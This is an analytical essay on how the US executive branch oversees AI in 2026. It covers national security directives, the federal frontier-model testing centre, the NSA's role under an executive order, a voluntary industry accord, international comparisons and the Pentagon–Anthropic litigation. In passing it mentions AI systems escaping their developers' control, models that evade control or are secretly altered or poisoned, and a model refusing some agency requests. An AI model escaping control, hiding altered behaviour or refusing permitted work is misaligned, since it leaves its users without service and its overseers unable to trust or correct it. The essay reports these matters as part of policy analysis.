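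The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is outside the president's control. In a 2025 review of generative AI, GAO found that the agencies it selected were using the technology more, had run into several difficulties, and were still writing their policies while the requirements changed.

### Separate rules for defence and intelligence

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules for their other AI too. The Defense Department must follow those rules for its ordinary systems, such as personnel software, but does not have to list individual uses in the inventory. The inventory's count of 3,611 uses therefore leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national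 security uses at other agencies.

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI in national security. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required risk checks for others. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance and replaced them with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

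NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", and the officials decide what is appropriate. They also had to produce a classified annex. The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since the law already forbids it.

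The Pentagon issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised them in January 2023. Senior officials must review such a weapon twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The directive does not apply to laboratory work or early experiments. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

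NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive by early September 2026 and to review it every year. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's mission as building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly. The article, published in December, does not mention a revised directive. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the laws the project needs. Hegseth is thus responsible both for getting autonomous weapons to troops quickly and for the rules that could slow that work.

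In the defence act for 2026, reproduced by the legal database ETO AGORA, Congress requires the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last. In June 2026 lawmakers were also considering a bill to put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the bill passed, a later secretary could not drop those rules without Congress.

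### The case for letting the executive supervise itself

The administration's main argument is speed. According to NSPM-11, earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI while rival states built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Directives are also quicker to correct than statutes, which matters for a technology that changes within months. Brookings found some evidence of delay in civilian agencies, where a risk-averse culture was one of several obstacles. Among uses with a stage of development listed in the inventory, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet deployed.

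Expertise is a better argument for self-assessment in civilian agencies. A benefits office knows its own data and the usual mistakes in its claims. OMB could not examine 3,611 systems in any depth, and a new outside inspector would need years to learn what the agencies know. But this only justifies letting agencies run the tests. An outside body could still check a sample of the results or approve waivers.

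The third argument is democratic accountability. The president is elected and can dismiss the officials who run these systems. Congress can also hold hearings, change the law or cut a programme's budget. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 stressed "clear lines" of accountability. An independent regulator would blur those lines because voters could not remove it.

Such accountability depends on Congress and voters finding out what agencies do. In June 2026, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, asked in a letter how the new weapons directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops (Gallego 2026). He doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the risks, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident. A letter from one senator can draw attention to a rule but does not compel the Pentagon to answer. A committee can issue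 a subpoena, but the president's party is usually reluctant to subpoena its own administration.

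## Who tests frontier models, and whom do the testers answer to?

The US executive branch writes the rules for its own AI. It also tests the most capable commercial models, through the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Neither body can forbid a release, and both answer to the president.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

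In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it CAISI, and gave it a more commercial mandate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The stated purposes of its agreements include voluntary product improvements and understanding how the United States compares with foreign competitors. The centre became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

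By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One model may account for several evaluations. NIST did not say how many evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model, which would be a better measure of the centre's influence.

Developers often give the centre a version of a model with reduced or no safeguards. A tester who sees only refusals cannot tell what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) group. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the group's members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

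Agencies that want to use the models can therefore be involved in the civilian centre's work. An NSA expert can help to evaluate a model that the NSA may later use, and a version without safeguards is close to what a hacking unit would want. The agreements may forbid testers to use a model for anything but evaluation, but outsiders cannot easily check. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, without explanation.

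### What the centre can block

The centre cannot make a developer submit a model, fix it or delay it. Transformer pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to act on the centre's findings, and that no statute set out the centre's responsibilities.

The Commerce Department itself has more power. On 12 June 2026 it placed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to both until the administration lifted the controls. The centre appears to have tested one of the models only days before the department imposed them. Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders.

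Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said that the government had requested the limit and that it had told the government who the partners were. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that such steps together amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but it accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. The two episodes show that the government can hold up a release, but not that it will do so whenever, or only when, its testers find a danger.

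### What the centre can publish

The June 2026 order to stop publishing model assessments drew objections from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

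The halt was not complete, since in July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said they had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

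Every evaluation that Budd and Khanna cited by name was of a Chinese model. A government that promotes its own AI industry has more reason to publicise a rival's flaws than those of its suppliers. An innocent explanation is that American developers share unreleased models in confidence, whereas anyone can download and test many of the Chinese ones. Promotion alone also does not easily explain Khanna's main complaint. He objected that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to publish them where appropriate.

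### The centre moves closer to the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head.

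Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

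That plan is consistent with what two former officials told the Associated Press in November about informal reporting to a White House office, though neither story cites a written order. The centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure that the US continued to lead the field. It did not say whether White House staff can alter or suppress a test result.

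A reasonable argument for the move is that officials who work next to the president's advisers may find it easier to get their findings considered. The centre's tests barely affected the decisions of June 2026. But an informal reporting line leaves little record. If a White House adviser asks a tester to soften a finding, a congressional committee may later find no document that shows who asked.

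Cairncross also promotes the industry that the centre tests. In August he told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day the White House told developers that its new testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, which is a strong reason to test it before release. The timing does not prove that the White House excluded these models because it wanted to promote them, and it has not published the programme's rules.

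### How Executive Order 14409 works

While officials were drafting the order in May 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The final text, signed on 2 June, gave the decisive role to the NSA. Section 3 sets out the following process:

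1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark, which is a set of tests for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. They consult the White House and NIST.
2. They set a threshold on that benchmark.
3. The NSA director determines whether a model is a covered frontier model, after consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
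4. A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks and power companies.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April. The government can have access from 1 March, 60 days before the public. The order does not require any gap between the two releases, so if the developer released the model to everyone on 31 March, the government could have access only 30 days before the public.

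An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the government's review. Hours before the planned ceremony, Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". The wish to promote American AI therefore helped determine how long the government has to test it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify risks, and that major developers might decline to take part.

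A developer can refuse access but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out in Breaking Defense. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, but it also attaches no penalty to the label.

The order's promise about licensing is also limited to section 3. According to the text published by the White House, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to create one, but the promise doesn't limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

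The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tends to evade its developer's control, unless the model is also good enough at hacking. CAISI can test for such dangers under its own agreements, but its findings can affect the label only if the NSA director chooses to consider them.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. The White House kept the testing framework unpublished and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued federal agencies over this secrecy, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

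### The NSA director as standard-setter and judge

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu argued that the framework loses credibility because the NSA director both helps to set the standard and applies it. An official with both roles can change which models are covered without falsifying a test. Suppose three models score 52, 58 and 66 on the benchmark and the threshold is 60, so only the last is covered. An official who has seen the scores can include the second model by lowering the threshold to 55, or exclude all three by raising it to 70. If a separate body had fixed the threshold before the tests, the official would have to dispute a score to change the result, and a second tester could check that score.

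The order divides the work of writing the standard among three departments, so the NSA director does not write it alone. But the sentence that lets the director make "such a determination" comes right after the words about determining the threshold. It could mean that the director decides only whether each model qualifies, or that the director also makes the final decision on the threshold itself. In either case, the director must consult other officials, but none of them has a veto.

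Liu's second criticism is that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a company that is denied it cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked government connections. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical administration that secretly gave its own party early access before an election and denied it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened. Liu suggested publishing criteria for partners and using outside assessors for the benchmark.

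### What the NSA does with frontier models

In August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to make use of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could range from ordinary use of a company's service to security tests on classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model.

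The same article summarised a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba said a human would always check that the agency's use of AI was legal. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, was building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier. In April the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers had access to Mythos, but CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not.

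This gives the NSA a direct interest in the label, because once the director designates a model, a participating developer gives the government early access to it. An agency that wants access to every model therefore gains from a low threshold. Under the order, access is subject to requirements on confidentiality and "use", so the framework may forbid the NSA to use a model for operations during the 30 days, but the public cannot know because the framework is secret. A low threshold might also be the cautious choice, because more of the dangerous models would be tested, so even an outsider who knew the threshold could not easily tell whether caution or self-interest explained it.

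Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute, which probably would not have happened if the NSA's needs had governed the administration's policy. The episode shows that the NSA can lose an argument inside the government. But it is poor evidence that the government will put safety ahead of operations, because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

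### The case for the NSA

In the letter defending the Commerce Department's testers, Budd also called the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class" and critical to assessing leading models. The NSA knows about unpublished attacks and software flaws, and can check whether a model finds them. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a basic budget of $10 million a year, too little to pay for a comparable staff.

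The government also has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. NSA staff already have the clearances and secure facilities for this work.

These arguments are stronger for the NSA's part in testing than for its power to decide. The Commerce centre's agreements already allow classified testing, and NSA experts take part through TRAINS. A civilian official with a clearance could receive their results and make the final determination. Ropes & Gray pointed out to its clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes this decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill to create a civilian framework, argued that AI governance should be where people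 can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

A defender of the order could answer that a civilian without the NSA's knowledge would sign whatever the NSA recommended. Something like this happened in Robodebt, when the Ombudsman accepted the department's assurance that its scheme was lawful. So a civilian decision-maker would add little without staff who could challenge the NSA's findings, and the centre in the Commerce Department has lost two directors in a year.

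### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

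The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, so it does not rule out stricter rules.

In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The most prominent is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. As the administration's new "AI czar", he must also coordinate its efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, Reuters reported. Clayton therefore oversees intelligence agencies that have orders to adopt frontier models quickly, promotes the industry that makes those models, and helps run the safety pact that binds that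 industry. A dual role is most troublesome when both functions answer to the same superior, and here that superior is a single official below the president.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told the companies in mid-October to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models. On 3 December it met executives from the six companies to set deadlines, according to *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and set dates in January 2027 for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. The auditors may therefore be in place a few weeks before there are agreed standards to audit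 against.

These auditors will work for the companies they examine. They have no military or intelligence use for a model, which avoids one conflict of interest, but a company can replace an auditor whose reports it dislikes. The government could correct for this by checking the auditors' work, but in November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Clayton may instead let the industry oversee more of itself by setting up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

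The accord and the Commerce Department's testing programme also have different members. Microsoft signed a testing agreement in May but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but NIST did not name them among its testing partners in May.

### How the UK, the EU and China compare

In the UK, the EU and China, the body that oversees frontier models is part of a government or executive that promotes AI. These bodies differ much more in their legal powers than in whom they answer to.

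| Body | Parent | Promotion duties | Legal powers over models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Point of contact for industry, in a department that promotes growth | None of its own, although the department can use export controls | Mostly stopped in June 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department promotes AI and signs partnerships with developers | None | Research and some test results |
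| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | The Commission funds and promotes European AI | Can demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and seek fines | A list of models with systemic risk, but no general duty to publish test results |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Chinese government and Communist Party | Shares a duty to encourage generative AI | Can require security assessments and act against services that break the rules | Names of registered services, but not full assessments |

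Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer put the American budget at $15 million, because it included half of a two-year loan, and the British budget at almost six times that, or just under $90 million.

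The British institute's extra money seems to help it find more faults. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the American centre. This comparison may be unfair to the centre, since developers decide what to include and some of its work is classified. Still, the reports show that a government tester can find faults in frontier models and let the public know about them.

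The British institute's independence is harder to assess. It is part of the ministry that has signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. According to Privacy International, officials there call their work with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than procurement because they want to develop the tools further, not just buy them. A critical test result could embarrass a partner that the ministry's plans for public services depend on.

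Britain's AI Security Institute has close links to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Axios reported that Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they get access to Mythos through the institute. It is not clear what they use the model for. If they use it in operations as well as for testing, the institute is also supplying a product to the intelligence services, and a developer that wants an independent safety test must accept that those services may get the model too.

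The EU AI Office has enforcement powers that the other two lack. The AI Act's duties on the most powerful models are binding, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted when it compared Trump's order with European law. Acting through the office, the Commission can demand documents and examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine developers and require them to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

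The Commission's main conflict of interest comes from promoting European AI. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including money for four very large computing sites to train complex models. A Commission that wants Europe to have its own frontier developers may hesitate to fine one of them, or may be harder on their American rivals. But it has no army, intelligence service or police force, so it has much less operational use for a dangerous model than the US government does. The member states do have such uses, which they protected through the AI Act's national security exclusion, but they do not decide whether a commercial model complies with the Act.

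The Cyberspace Administration of China has strong powers but little independence from the state. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The authorities can order a provider to correct violations and can suspend its service. Under the same measures, officials are also to encourage innovation in generative AI. The ministries that promote industry and technology helped issue the measures.

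The Chinese assessments focus more on political content, discrimination and personal data than on hacking ability, so passing one reveals little about the dangers that the NSA's benchmark measures. Moonshot could therefore register a public chatbot under these rules without showing what the underlying model could do in a cyberattack, which the British and American testers examined in Kimi K3.

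## What happened when the Pentagon rejected an AI supplier's limits?

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The executive branch also tests Anthropic's models, through the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, so the company was in dispute with a customer that oversees it.

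Two lawsuits revealed emails and memos that neither side would normally publish. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and awarded it a two-year contract in July 2025.

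Anthropic gave military users looser terms than commercial users. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The contract set these limits, but Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

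In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon partly controls what "lawful" means, because it can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore also accepts whatever the department's later rules allow. The law also permits much more surveillance than analysts have ever had time to do. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel records and social media posts on a million Americans. Its staff might read a few thousand of the files, but a model could write a profile of all million people without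 the agency needing any new legal power.

### From emails to an ultimatum

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The emails became public in one of the lawsuits at the end of June. In *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, Constantin (2026) concluded that the two men were fighting over who decides how the military uses frontier AI, not over access to Claude.

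The tone was mostly polite. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But both sides argued in public. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

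Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. He was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to military systems and indispensable to the military.

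Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped even a caterer at an army base from using Claude.

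Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. Offices in the Commerce Department removed the company's products from their systems.

Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had written the memo justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

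### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that no supplier should be able to overrule the people who run the armed forces, because voters elect the president who appoints them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

According to Michael, for example, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, a company that offers to grant exceptions keeps the power to refuse them, so the department had some reason to worry.

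The second argument is about trust. In his memo, Michael warned that a supplier that objected to military uses might secretly change how its model behaved, and that the buyer might not notice because the product is so opaque. He cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Government lawyers added that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Both examples are weak. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

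The government denies retaliation. It argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly, and that officials would not have kept negotiating if the company's public statements had been the problem. It also noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only when the company refused to remove its limits. Setty (2026) reports in *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* that the department told the federal appeals court in Washington in May that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion under the law.

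Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also filed a brief for the government in that court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that the military cannot plan properly if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon had the right to do so, but it does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

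### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that its limits reflected what its models could safely do and gaps in the law. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

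As models improve, the case for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons should weaken, at least on technical grounds, because the models will be more reliable. But the case against using it for mass surveillance should grow stronger, since better models would also make surveillance more effective.

Anthropic also gave moral reasons, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A critic could fairly reply that nobody elected Anthropic to apply its values to the army. Anthropic answered that the department makes military decisions, that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and that the department was free to hire someone else.

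Anthropic claimed in its lawsuit that the government had punished it for its views. It estimated that, with the measures in full force, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the department, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the government's actions. Anthropic produced these figures for the lawsuit, and the government responded by citing reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then.

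### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March 2026.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
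| First ruling | 26 March: measures suspended | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Latest ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Legal ground | Free speech, due process, the 2010 law and administrative law | Hegseth stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She concluded that Anthropic's public stance was a substantial motive for the measures and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway. She relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice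 of the security concerns and no chance to answer them.

The designation also failed under the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from a supplier openly refusing a contract term.

Technical evidence helped decide this point. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic explained that it hands over a finished model, which it cannot then access, change or switch off. To alter Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many other suppliers could also try to hide something in an update,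 and that the department decides when to install a new model.

Lin found that the department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael did the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply chain assessments of AI, because of its expertise. That may be true, but an official who wants a supplier to accept his terms has a reason to conclude that its refusal is dangerous. Under the regulations, somebody outside the negotiation would have made that judgment.

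Anthropic won only in part, because Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by lawful means. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth, in his order to contractors, to ban all business with Anthropic.

The judges in Washington were much more deferential. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might behave unpredictably and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

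In September, Katsas and Rao held for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. They wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

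Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 law covers the risk of sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that an American company was an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and more fundamentally about trust. Lin thought that distrust of an outspoken supplier was not evidence that it planned sabotage. The majority in Washington let the secretary decide how much distrust the military should tolerate in a product that nobody fully understands.

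Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government challenged Lin's March order. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

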